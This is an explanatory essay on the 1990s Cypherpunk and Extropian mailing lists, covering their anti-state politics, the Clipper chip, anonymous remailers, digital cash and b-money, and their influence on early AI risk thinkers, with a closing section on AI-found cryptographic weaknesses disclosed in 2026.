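# Cypherpunk and Extropian fear of the state in early AI risk thinking

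## Who were the cypherpunks and the Extropians, and who among them wrote about AI risk?

The Cypherpunks and the Extropians were two internet mailing lists of the 1990s and the loose movements around them. Cypherpunks were activists and programmers who wanted everyone to have strong cryptography to protect their privacy. Extropians were transhumanists, who believe humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence, and most were also libertarians. Both groups argued at length about how new technology would change the balance of power between individuals and governments. Several people who later founded or shaped the study of AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Wei Dai, wrote on one or both lists.

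That ancestry has led to the charge that the field took over the lists' threat model (a statement of who or what will cause harm, and how), with the state as the presumed villain, and so did not examine the private developers of AI. On this view, the early writers worried about governments and about misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. They missed the risk that a company could bring about power concentration, in which a few people gain decisive control over society. The charge assumes that the AI risk writers came out of these lists, and the evidence for that varies a good deal from person to person.

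### The two lists

A mailing list ran on ordinary e-mail. People subscribed by writing to the administrator, and then received every message sent to the list's address. Volunteers archived many of the threads, which were groups of messages under one subject line, so anyone can still read messages from 1993.

The Extropians came first. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, and his friend Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several members, says the first issue had a print run of fifty copies. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the pair's Extropy Institute to 1990 and its e-mail list to 1991. Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the list, as More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing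 degrees of separation*.

"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) used it to mean the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. He also promised articles on how "spontaneous order" could help people handle accelerating change. The phrase comes from free-market economics and means order that arises from many people's separate choices rather than from a central planner.

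The Cypherpunks first met in September 1992 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and their mailing list opened the next month. Eric Hughes organised the first meeting and ran the list, John Gilmore lent his company's premises, and Tim May, a former Intel physicist, supplied most of the doctrine, which he called crypto-anarchy. He predicted, and hoped, that encryption and untraceable payment would put much of social and economic life beyond the reach of governments. The group's name began as a joke by Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine *Mondo 2000*. May (1992) introduced the new list to the Extropians in *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*, reporting that by Thanksgiving it had about a hundred subscribers, including journalists and a few military addresses. By 1994 the list had between 500 and 700 subscribers.

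The two archives are similar in size. The Cypherpunks list carried more than 98,000 posts between 1992 and 1998. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable edition, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. In July 1996, after the Extropians list had moved to a new server, More (1996) wrote in *The Extropian Principles* that posts were "now appearing on the archive". But the record of the previous five years, when contact with the Cypherpunks was probably closest, is much less complete, and messages from then often survive because somebody copied them to the Cypherpunks list.

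### How close the lists were

The Cypherpunks and Extropians mailing lists were very close for about eighteen months. May's Thanksgiving message noted that several Extropians were already active on Cypherpunks, and he was a heavy contributor to the Extropians list. In September 1993 a subscriber named Richard Kennaway was about to type the Extropians list's command for hiding a thread when he noticed he was reading Cypherpunks, which had no such command. He asked whether Cypherpunks could borrow the Extropians' software.

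Ray Cromwell (1993), one of the software's developers and a member of both lists, replied in *Re: a horrible conspiracy revealed!* He also described a plan to turn the Extropians list into a small economy. Members would pay five to ten dollars a year and receive electronic money, which they would spend on postage for their messages and trade among themselves. The money would follow the designs of the cryptographer David Chaum, so that even the list's administrators could not track it. Cromwell said the plan was still only an idea, but it shows how far each group had taken up the other's enthusiasms.

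The two groups' social circles also overlapped. On the eve of the first Extropian conference, *(Fwd) PARTY* (Whitaker, 1994) invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to a house in Cupertino.

By then the two lists' closest period was over. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that the Extropians list had been the busier of the two for most of 1993, but by early 1994 both he and Metzger had left it. Traffic then collapsed to 24 messages from 21 people in late May and early June, according to a statistics report that Wilson (1994) forwarded to Cypherpunks, with a joke about May's departure, in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. The list later recovered, and most of the surviving Extropian discussion of AI dates from that recovery, after May and Metzger, its two most prominent cypherpunks, had left.

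### Who was on which list

Popular accounts tend to repeat one roster of famous Extropians, which the searchable edition of the archive takes from Wikipedia: Julian Assange, Bostrom, Dai, Eric Drexler, Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Szabo, Yudkowsky and one or two others. Such a roster mixes people who posted every day with people the movement merely admired. Archived posts are better evidence, and they clearly place four well-known people on both mailing lists: May, Metzger, Finney and Dai.

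Dai, a cryptographer, matters most here because his writing can be followed without a break from cryptography to AI safety. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads he started on Cypherpunks from August 1994 to November 1998 (the page's own summary stops at 1996, but its entries continue), on Extropians from 1997 to 2003, on Yudkowsky's later list SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on the website LessWrong from 2009. On 18 September 1997 he asked the Cypherpunks whether, if a ban on cryptography was bound to come, an early one would be better for them. Six days later he started an Extropians thread called "tunneling through the Singularity". The timeline's dates leave out his replies to other people, so they understate how long he was active. Dai's personal website still lists his designs for anonymous communication and digital money alongside his writing on AI safety.

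Finney, a programmer, wrote one of the first anonymous remailers (a program that strips the sender's identity from e-mail and passes it on) with Hughes. In November 1992 he explained to the Cypherpunks why such tools mattered, in *Why remailers* (1992). Six years later he was on the Extropians list debating the Singularity, which in these discussions means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history expected to follow. In one exchange, Finney and Hanson (1998) argued over how fast progress could speed up, and Finney worried about "social shear", with some people racing ahead while others hung back. He doubted the more dramatic AI scenarios, though. In an exchange preserved in *Re: >H RE: Present dangers to transhumanism* (Yudkowsky, 1999), Yudkowsky called many list members naive technophiles, and Finney answered that many of them did not accept the "runaway AI/singularity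 scenario" at all.

Hanson, an economist, was certainly an Extropian. He also worked on the cypherpunks' subject. *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?* (Hanson 1994) examined an FBI proposal to require telephone and computer companies to keep wiretapping cheap. Two years later, in *Re: Brin on Privacy*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Hanson (1996) expected encryption and cheap cameras to spread together, giving people more privacy online and less in the street. None of this shows that he was on the Cypherpunks mailing list.

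The evidence linking Szabo to these groups is weaker than his reputation suggests. He wrote about smart contracts, agreements that software helps to enforce, and contributed to the magazine *Extropy*. An earlier version of *Smart Contracts* (Szabo 1996) ran in issue no. 16, according to a note in the paper. The evidence that he was on the e-mail list comes from later accounts, such as the one in CryptoCoinsNews.

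In January 2023, Bostrom, a philosopher, apologised for a racist e-mail he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, acknowledging that he had been on the list. Accounts of the movement usually include Anders Sandberg, later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, and Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology. Goertzel names Drexler among the well-known figures behind the movement, but this does not show that Drexler posted to the list.

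| Person | Cypherpunks | Extropians | Part in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Yes, 1994–98 | Yes, 1997–2003 | SL4, then LessWrong |
| Hal Finney | Yes, from 1992 | Yes, 1998–99 at least | Debated the Singularity; doubted runaway AI |
| Tim May | Yes, from the start | Yes, until about early 1994 | Not established |
| Perry Metzger | Yes, by 1993 | Started the list; left by early 1994 | Not established |
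| Robin Hanson | Not established | Yes, 1996–98 at least | Debated Yudkowsky on the pace of AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not established | Yes, 1998–99 at least | Co-founded the Singularity Institute |
| Nick Bostrom | Not established | Yes, by his own account | Developed the idea of the singleton |
| Nick Szabo | Secondary accounts only | Magazine article; list by secondary accounts | Not established |
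| Eric Drexler | Not established | Secondary accounts only | Wrote on the dangers of nanotechnology and AI |
| Anders Sandberg | Not established | Secondary accounts only | Worked with Bostrom at Oxford |

Someone whose presence on a list is "not established" may still have been on it. But the people who did most to found the study of AI risk appear on the Extropian side, and of the four confirmed on both lists, only Dai went on to write about AI safety for decades. If the Cypherpunks' fear of the state reached Yudkowsky or Bostrom, it probably came second-hand, through Extropian culture, which had already absorbed it, or through Finney and Dai.

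### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, started his own mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent". He admired the intelligence of its members and counted "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics" among their favourite topics, but he thought they talked too little about what to do now and lacked the resources to do anything. Philosophy and ethics were off-topic on the new list, and he referred anyone who wanted them back to the Extropians. He hoped to attract AI researchers, science-fiction authors and "Internet tycoons", and he expected to relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire who was mildly interested. In the announcement, he treated private money as something the project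 lacked, not as a danger.

That September, Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the Extropians how their own institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had begun: who founded them, where the early funders came from, and what the charters said. He promised nothing, but said readers could guess why he wanted to know. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as a nonprofit to speed the creation of superhuman AI. Goertzel, writing in September 2000, traced the institute to discussions on the Singularitarian list. Its first project was "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could rewrite its own code to make itself steadily smarter. Safety became the institute's main concern only afterwards, as Yudkowsky grew more worried about the risks. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

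Many of the Extropian arguments about AI moved to another mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much ideas about the future disturb people. Starting in 2009, much of the conversation moved to LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, where Dai began posting that April.

Three terms from this period recur in the later debates. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for a superhuman AI designed to be benevolent. In his Sysop Scenario, he conjectured that such an AI would act as a system operator for the whole solar system and block any use of force between its inhabitants. Bostrom's broader term, singleton, covers any world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whether a government, an AI or something else. These ideas were awkward for people who had learned to favor spontaneous order, since each puts a single authority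 over everyone.

### What their politics were

The Extropians were more politically uniform than the cypherpunks. The institute's 1997 notice, written by More, listed "centralized, coercive governance" beside death among the dogmas to be challenged, and offered articles on how to abolish income tax and how free markets might take over the useful functions of government. Goertzel judged that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all of the state, and he noted that Extropian doctrine ruled out socialist members. His judgment is an acquaintance's impression, and he was hostile to the politics, but the movement's own literature supports it fairly well.

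May described the Cypherpunks as more mixed. In his 1992 message, he mentioned socialists, Marxists and activists from the AIDS campaign Act Up! alongside the libertarians. He also said that subscribers almost never argued about politics, which he knew would surprise readers of the Extropians list. In 1993 he guessed that half the subscribers were strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth were liberal or left-wing, but he could not place the rest.

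Craig Jarvis, a security strategist completing a doctorate at Royal Holloway, checked that picture against the archive in 2021. He estimated that a core of about 200 people wrote most of the posts, and he profiled forty of them. He chose some because they posted most, and others because they were ideologically or historically important or linked the list to the wider digital-rights movement. He gathered biographical details from personal websites and LinkedIn. The 22 people whose ages he could estimate averaged just under 34 at the start of 1993. Of the 36 he could locate, all but Assange lived in the United States. He counted 35 technologists, about 23 of them with a background in cryptography, and a surprising number of lawyers.

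Of the forty people sampled, fourteen never declared their politics on the list, and most of the other twenty-six were libertarians. Jarvis concluded that the community was highly educated and primarily libertarian, with a streak of anarchism. The sample supports that conclusion for the most vocal and influential members, but it is weak evidence about the hundreds who mostly read. It also included clear dissenters, such as Phil Karn, who was uneasy with the anarchist talk in 1992 and hoped that good cryptography would make for good government.

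Beltramini (2020), in *Against technocratic authoritarianism*, argues that the libertarian label covers only part of what the Cypherpunks believed. He places them in the political history of the Bay Area, as heirs to the 1960s counterculture and its fear of "technocracy", the historian Theodore Roszak's word for rule by experts who manipulate people into conformity without open force. He identifies a precursor to Roszak in the Berkeley student leader Mario Savio, who in 1964 compared the university to a factory that turned students into products for corporations, government or organised labour. Beltramini concludes that the movement opposed an emerging technocratic and authoritarian order in which surveillance would make individual autonomy obsolete. He grants that May was a libertarian, but points out that May acknowledged a debt to Michel Foucault, who was not a free-market thinker, as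 well as to Ayn Rand.

If Beltramini is right, the charge against the AI risk writers starts from a caricature of their predecessors, because the technocracy that Roszak and Savio attacked included corporate managers as well as officials. Beltramini suggested that the Cypherpunks turned to technology because democracy was broken, not because it was wrong, but Jarvis was not persuaded and found little sign of that distinction in their posts. He quoted Metzger, who wrote in March 1993 that if we learn anything from history, it is how often governments decay and fall into the hands of "evil men". His sample also had thirteen confirmed members on the east coast and ten on the west, which doesn't fit well with a story about San Francisco. Beltramini explains well where the fear of surveillance came from, but much of his account rests on speeches from the 1960s. Jarvis has better evidence of what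 the members wrote in the 1990s, when they named the government most readily as their adversary.

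## What did they fear the state would do, and how was cryptography meant to prevent it?

Cypherpunks and many Extropians feared that computer networks would give governments total surveillance at almost no cost. People were moving their conversations, purchases and work onto networks, where every message and payment leaves a record that a machine can copy and search. A government that could read those records would no longer need informers, and it could tax, license or forbid whatever it saw. Their defence was to encrypt messages and payments so that officials could learn nothing useful from the records.

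In a 1985 article, before either list existed, David Chaum, whose electronic money the Extropians had wanted for their postage scheme, warned of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits, whereabouts and associates from ordinary consumer purchases. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022), a scholarly survey of the movement, treats that article as the movement's starting point. In 1991 John Gilmore told a conference that he wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". He wanted encryption that even the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, could not break. A legislature can repeal a privacy law and an agency can secretly ignore it, but neither can change the mathematics behind a cipher.

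### May's forecast

Greg Downing asked the Extropians list what its members meant to do about government intervention, which nearly all of them seemed to think undesirable. Tim May replied in November 1993 with *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he had written in 1988. May (1993) answered that strong cryptography would make the power of the state decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly". He argued that governments would struggle to tax or coerce people when they could not tell which continent those people were on.

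In the manifesto, May predicted that two people would soon be able to talk, trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names. Networks would pass their encrypted messages along routes that nobody could trace, and a trader's reputation would matter more than credit ratings did at the time. He thought the theory had existed for a decade and that computers were only then becoming fast enough to use it. He expected the state to try to slow this down, citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders, and he conceded that many of these concerns would be valid.

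Two weeks later, May said he suspected that the national "data superhighway" the Clinton administration was promoting would become the mandatory standard. Every packet would then need a "license plate" identifying where it came from, and officials could trace and tax network traffic much as they charge trucks for using roads. He called this "my biggest speculative leap", but he was surer that the talk of fair access was cover for regaining control of a network that had grown up without any.

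May did not think a government crackdown on strong cryptography would work. The government would have to outlaw unapproved encryption, inspect data packets on demand and police all telecommunications across its borders. He argued that this was impractical because American law protects what people tell their priests and lawyers, compressed files look much like encrypted ones, and there was already too much data to inspect. "A Soviet-style crackdown is not in the cards," he wrote, though he still wanted people to fight. He was more confident than afraid in these messages, although he is often remembered for his fear of the state.

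May's account of how the state would collapse is the weakest part of his argument. He accepted that the engineer at Lockheed and the cashier at Safeway would go on paying taxes. But he expected consultants, writers and people who sold information to hide much of their income. As word got around, everyone else would stop supporting the system, and eventually there would be a tax revolt. He preferred to call this the "crypto phase change" rather than the "Singularity", because he believed in sudden transitions but not in infinite spikes. But people who hear that consultants are dodging tax might just as well demand stricter enforcement. May's only reason for expecting a revolt was that the national debt had already made the tax system shaky.

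### The Clipper chip

By then the lists had a real government proposal to argue about, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced on 16 April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls but had a built-in way for police to listen. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a "voluntary program" with industry that would improve the privacy of telephone calls while meeting the needs of law enforcement.

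The government had strong leverage over manufacturers, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Americans could legally encrypt whatever they liked at home, but the law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to export them. Blaze called Clipper the carrot that went with this stick, since companies could export it freely. He worked at AT&T, which in 1992 had announced a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption and no built-in access for the police. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government, without any new law, persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

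The method was called key escrow, because the government would hold a copy of every chip's key in reserve. It worked like this:

1. Two telephones agree on a session key, a secret number that they use for one call only. The chips scramble the speech with that key, using Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret.
2. Before the chips will decrypt anything, each needs a valid Law Enforcement Access Field from the other. The field contains the sending chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip has encrypted with its own permanent "unit key". The chip then encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips share.
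3. Police who are tapping the line record both the call and the field. They open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
4. They give the serial number to two escrow agencies, and each agency returns its share of that chip's unit key.
5. They combine the shares to get the unit key, K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. The unit key unlocks the session key, and the session key unlocks the call.

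Neither share reveals anything about the unit key without the other, so a corrupt clerk at one agency could not eavesdrop. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listed as an escrow agent in Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, and the other was a division of the Treasury. Splitting the key gives much less protection when government departments cooperate, which was the case the cypherpunks cared about.

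Critics also had practical objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group Gilmore had co-founded, complained that the administration had made up its mind before any public discussion and that the cipher was classified. Blaze remembered people asking why criminals would use a system the government had announced it could read, and how anyone would protect the database of keys. Schneier pointed out that a caller might attach another person's access field to a call, causing police to trace it to the wrong chip. Even if nobody did this, a defendant could claim in court that somebody had.

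May read the announcement on the day it came out. In his covering note to the Cypherpunks, *White House Public Encryption Management Fact Sheet* (1993), he suggested that the list keep a doomsday clock like the one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and he set it at "10 minutes before midnight". He was especially disturbed by a mention of civil forfeiture, the power to seize property linked to crime, which he took as an implicit threat to scare people into using the chip. He was probably misreading a passage about how the government would pay for the chips. In the directive on encryption in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993), the President told the Attorney General to buy encryption devices for the government with money from a forfeiture fund.

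The fear that Clipper would become compulsory was better founded. According to a New York Times story that a subscriber posted to the Cypherpunks list as *NYT article* (1994), industry executives also worried that a federal standard would be the first step towards prescribing the technology for private companies. The government never made Clipper mandatory, but AT&T's experience shows how much the government could achieve without a mandate. The cypherpunk Phil Karn thought the NSA had a more mundane motive and wanted escrow only to avoid blame if a terrorist used one of its ciphers.

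The White House defended Clipper in its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), agreeing that encryption protected business secrets and personal privacy but warning that terrorists and drug dealers could use it too. That spring Blaze tested a sample device from the NSA and found that the check on the access field was weak. A user could have the strong cipher while sending a field that was useless to the police. The flaw did not let outsiders listen to calls, but it meant that Clipper might be no more useful to the government than the encryption already on the market. NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic design objective and that its use was strictly voluntary.

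Clipper faded away, as did several later versions called "key recovery". By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. Blaze thought his paper may have hastened this, but that escrow would have failed anyway. The database of keys was too attractive a target, and Clipper needed special hardware when software was making encryption almost free.

Clipper gave the cypherpunks good evidence that their fear was reasonable. The government had tried to build its own access into everyday communications, using a secret cipher and pressure on a large company. Clipper's defeat fits their theory less well. Gilmore had wanted mathematics instead of laws, but public criticism, bad economics and an ordinary change in the export regulations defeated Clipper. Blaze was able to publish partly because managers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research division, defended his right to do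 so, even though AT&T was selling the product.

### How two strangers would trade

Besides opposing Clipper, the cypherpunks wanted people to be able to do business without any government knowing. May gave the Extropians the example of someone who wants to check past complaints against a lawyer before hiring one, but the bar associations don't share them with outsiders. He imagined a business called "Reputations R Us" that would sell such records from a Caribbean island or from nowhere in particular. Suppose Alice wants to buy one record for a dollar, and she and the seller are strangers who both want to stay anonymous.

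Alice starts with public-key encryption. The seller publishes a public key under its business name. Anyone can encrypt a message with that key, but only the seller has the private key that decrypts it. Alice encrypts her question and includes a new public key of her own, which the seller uses to encrypt the answer. Somebody tapping her line cannot read the question, but they can still see that she wrote to the seller, when she wrote and how long the message was. That may be all an investigator needs.

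To hide this, she sends the message through a chain of three remailers, programs of the kind that Finney and Hughes wrote. She wraps it in three more layers of encryption, one for each remailer, like envelopes inside envelopes. The first remailer opens the outer envelope and finds the second remailer's address and another sealed envelope, which it sends on. The first remailer has Alice's address and the last has the seller's, but no remailer has both. The middle one has only the addresses of the other two.

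Someone watching every line might still match the messages going into a remailer with those coming out, so a careful remailer collects a batch of messages, makes them all the same size and sends them out in a different order. If the remailers do this well, a single honest one is enough to keep a message from being traced to its sender. The seller has no address for Alice, so it posts the encrypted answer in a public discussion group, where thousands of people can download it but only Alice can read it.

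She also has to pay, and a credit card would undo all this work. Chaum's solution was the blind signature, which lets a bank sign a digital coin without seeing its number. The bank has a public number e and a secret number d, and d reverses the effect of e. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by another public number, N. Alice derives a number m from a random serial number, picks a second random number r, and sends the bank m·rᵉ, which looks like noise. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs what she sent by raising it to the power d:

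(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r

Alice divides by r and is left with mᵈ, the bank's valid signature on a number the bank has never seen. She puts this coin in the envelope with her question. The seller sends the coin to the bank, which checks the signature, makes sure nobody has already spent the coin, and pays. The bank knows that Alice withdrew a dollar and that the seller deposited one, but it cannot link the two as long as many other customers are withdrawing dollars too. The seller still has to find a bank that will open an account under a pseudonym.

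| Alice's protection | What somebody tapping her line learns | What the other parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | Her question, the seller and the payment | The seller knows who she is, and the bank knows whom she paid |
| Encryption | That she wrote to the seller, when, and at what length | The seller reads the question and sees her address |
| Encryption and remailers | That she uses a remailer | The seller reads the question but has no address for her |
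| Encryption, remailers and digital cash | That she uses a remailer and a bank | The bank sees a withdrawal and a deposit that it cannot match |

May thought people could start before Chaum's digital money was available, using prepaid coupons that were each good for one database query. He also thought strangers could keep each other honest without courts. A seller who signs everything with the same key builds up a reputation under that key, and escrow services could hold the money until the goods arrived. The need to protect a reputation deters cheating when the seller expects to earn more from future customers than from cheating the present one. It gives a buyer little protection against a seller who has just invented a pseudonym and can invent another.

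The scheme also doesn't protect Alice's own computer, where her question and her keys sit unencrypted. Blaze argued that this is why strong encryption did not put an end to police wiretaps. Encryption is very good at preventing wholesale interception but does remarkably little to stop investigators who have picked a target, because they can usually get at a machine that holds the text or the key. In 2011 he cited a federal wiretap report showing that police had met encryption in six of 3,194 cases the year before, and had still obtained the evidence in all six. So the disaster that law enforcement predicted in 1993 had not happened, and neither had the one that May predicted for the tax authorities. Encryption did work fairly well against the danger that first worried the cypherpunks, a government that reads everyone's messages because doing so costs almost nothing.

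### Wei Dai's b-money

Chaum's cash depends on a bank, and a government can find a bank and demand its records or close it. In 1998 Wei Dai sketched b-money, a currency that needed no bank. The participants, known to each other only by pseudonyms, would each keep a record of how much money every pseudonym owned. Bitcoin later used a similar idea. In a comment that cryptoanarchy.wiki's *Wei Dai* reproduces, Dai said that, as he understood it, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, had reinvented the idea independently and credited him after learning of his article.

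Dai had a more radical reason for working on this than privacy. He wrote that he was fascinated by May's crypto-anarchy, in which government is "not temporarily destroyed but permanently forbidden and permanently unnecessary". Most anarchists have to explain what would stop a gang or a new government from taking over once the old one had gone. Dai's answer was that nobody can threaten people without knowing their names or where they live, so violence would be impossible and a government would have nothing to do.

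The argument is sound, but it covers only what people do under a pseudonym. Everyone who uses a pseudonym also has a body and a home, and neighbours who know where they live. People who deal in software or advice could perhaps do much of their work in Dai's community, but they would still buy food and rent rooms in places where somebody could find them.

### How much government they wanted left

The members disagreed on how far to take this. Adam Back, a British cryptographer on the Cypherpunks list, wanted smaller government, May hoped for no government at all, and Karn wanted government to behave better. Eric Hughes's 1993 manifesto was mainly about privacy and the software needed to protect it. May told the Extropians that some cypherpunks wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

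The cypherpunks agreed more about their opponent than about how much government they wanted. Ramiro and de Queiroz cite research by Isadora Hellegren, who found that the cypherpunks defined internet freedom in opposition to the state. They did not call on the state to guarantee privacy as a right. People who wanted slightly lower taxes could therefore work on the same remailer as people who wanted none. They seldom had to settle what government was for, since they all wanted the same software first.

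### Extortion and murder

Untraceable markets are also useful to kidnappers and murderers, as May acknowledged in the manifesto when he predicted "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". In November 1993 Mike McNally raised a case from the first edition of Schneier's textbook, in which a kidnapper demands a ransom in Chaum's digital cash and has the bank publish its blind signatures in a newspaper. The kidnapper then removes the disguise from the coins and spends them. The bank has never seen the coins' numbers, so it cannot recognise them, and the police have no physical cash to follow.

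McNally was mostly worried about publicity. He imagined a television drama about greasy hackers with a pile of wailing babies in the corner, and thought the outrage might give the government an excuse to ban digital cash. May replied that the government would never willingly allow a system that made taxation almost impossible and enabled black markets, but that this did not mean it could prevent one.

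In the manifesto he had likewise treated the murders as something that would happen and would not halt the spread of crypto-anarchy. That prediction does not show that the result would be worth having. He came closer to a defence when he suggested that drug deals would be less violent if reputable digital banks held the drugs and the money until both sides were satisfied. But he never compared the lives this might save with the deaths that a market in assassination would cause. He had little reason to make the comparison if the technology was unstoppable, as he believed, so much of the moral case rested on that belief.

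### The mathematics in 2026

All of this assumed that Gilmore could have his encryption that not even the NSA could break. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and are not an immediate threat to the public.

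AI had been getting better at this for months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The company first showed these results to outside cryptographers and the US government (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), then released them for anyone to check.

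With the December discoveries, the companies instead told the US government promptly, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The public first heard of them on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

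Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

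Nobody with access to the findings has said publicly which algorithms they affect. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected early guesses. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem covered anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the two main families of public-key encryption. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. As of 6 December, it was unclear whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic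 say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026).

A cypherpunk of 1993 would have recognised part of this. An agency whose job is to intercept communications knows about a flaw in ciphers that people are using, and those people do not know which ciphers are affected. In other respects the NSA behaved unlike the agency described on the mailing lists. It urged its own side's networks to abandon the weak systems and pointed everyone else to published replacements, whereas an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the flaw would have had reason to keep quiet. The companies also argued, sensibly, that secrecy gives defenders time to switch before attackers learn the method. But outsiders have to take the word of the companies and two governments for most of this, and the cypherpunks wanted mathematics to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

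Mathematics can still protect privacy, though each cipher may do so only for a limited time. The companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing them. The exception, he said, would be if AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key cryptography needs.

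Replacing a cipher protects only the messages that people send afterwards. If the encryption Alice used years ago has since failed, somebody who recorded her order on her own line needs no other recording, because the outer envelope contains all the others. They can read the addresses of the three remailers, the name of the seller and the question she asked. Chaum's coin would protect her privacy better. Somebody who had broken the bank's key could forge as many coins as they liked, but they could not match her withdrawal to the seller's deposit from the bank's records alone, because the random number r hides the coin completely.

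## How did the two lists treat the power of private companies?

Most members of both lists who wrote about the power of private companies thought it much less dangerous than that of governments. They wanted people to protect themselves by withholding information or taking their business elsewhere, and they mostly opposed new laws. Alice's precautions fit this approach because they protected her from the seller and the bank as well as from a wiretapper.

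### Companies in the manifestos

Hughes grouped companies with governments in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), writing that nobody should expect "governments, corporations, or other large, faceless organizations" to grant privacy out of kindness, because they gain by talking about people. He argued that a shop that takes cash for a magazine does not need to know who the buyer is, and that an e-mail provider needs to know only how to deliver a message and how much the customer owes.

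Every new subscriber read nearly the same warning in the list's welcome message, which Hughes wrote. May reproduced it in *Goals and Ideology*, a chapter of the "Cyphernomicon", the very long FAQ he compiled for the list in 1994. He also mentioned that the subscribers included Wobblies, members of the radical union Industrial Workers of the World. He may have meant them when he told the Extropians that some cypherpunks wanted to take power away from multinationals.

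May expected cryptography to change corporations as well as governments, in ways that could hurt some large companies. He looked forward to cutting the "barbed wire around intellectual property". An employee would be able to sell a company's secrets on an anonymous market as easily as a soldier could sell the army's. May wanted free trade in information, and the damage to some companies was a side effect, not a remedy he proposed for corporate power.

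### Why they preferred leaving to laws

Hughes named companies as a threat, but he rejected laws against sharing what they know about their customers. He argued that when two parties deal with each other, each remembers what happened and may speak about it. A law against that would restrict free speech, which he thought even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. By this reasoning, a company's customer database is its memory and selling the database is a kind of speech, so customers can protect themselves only by revealing as little as possible beforehand.

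May gave similar advice in a post from the mid-1990s. He thought cypherpunks should work on tools such as encryption and digital money, and teach people that privacy is "best self-arranged", rather than lobby for limits on what private individuals or companies could do.

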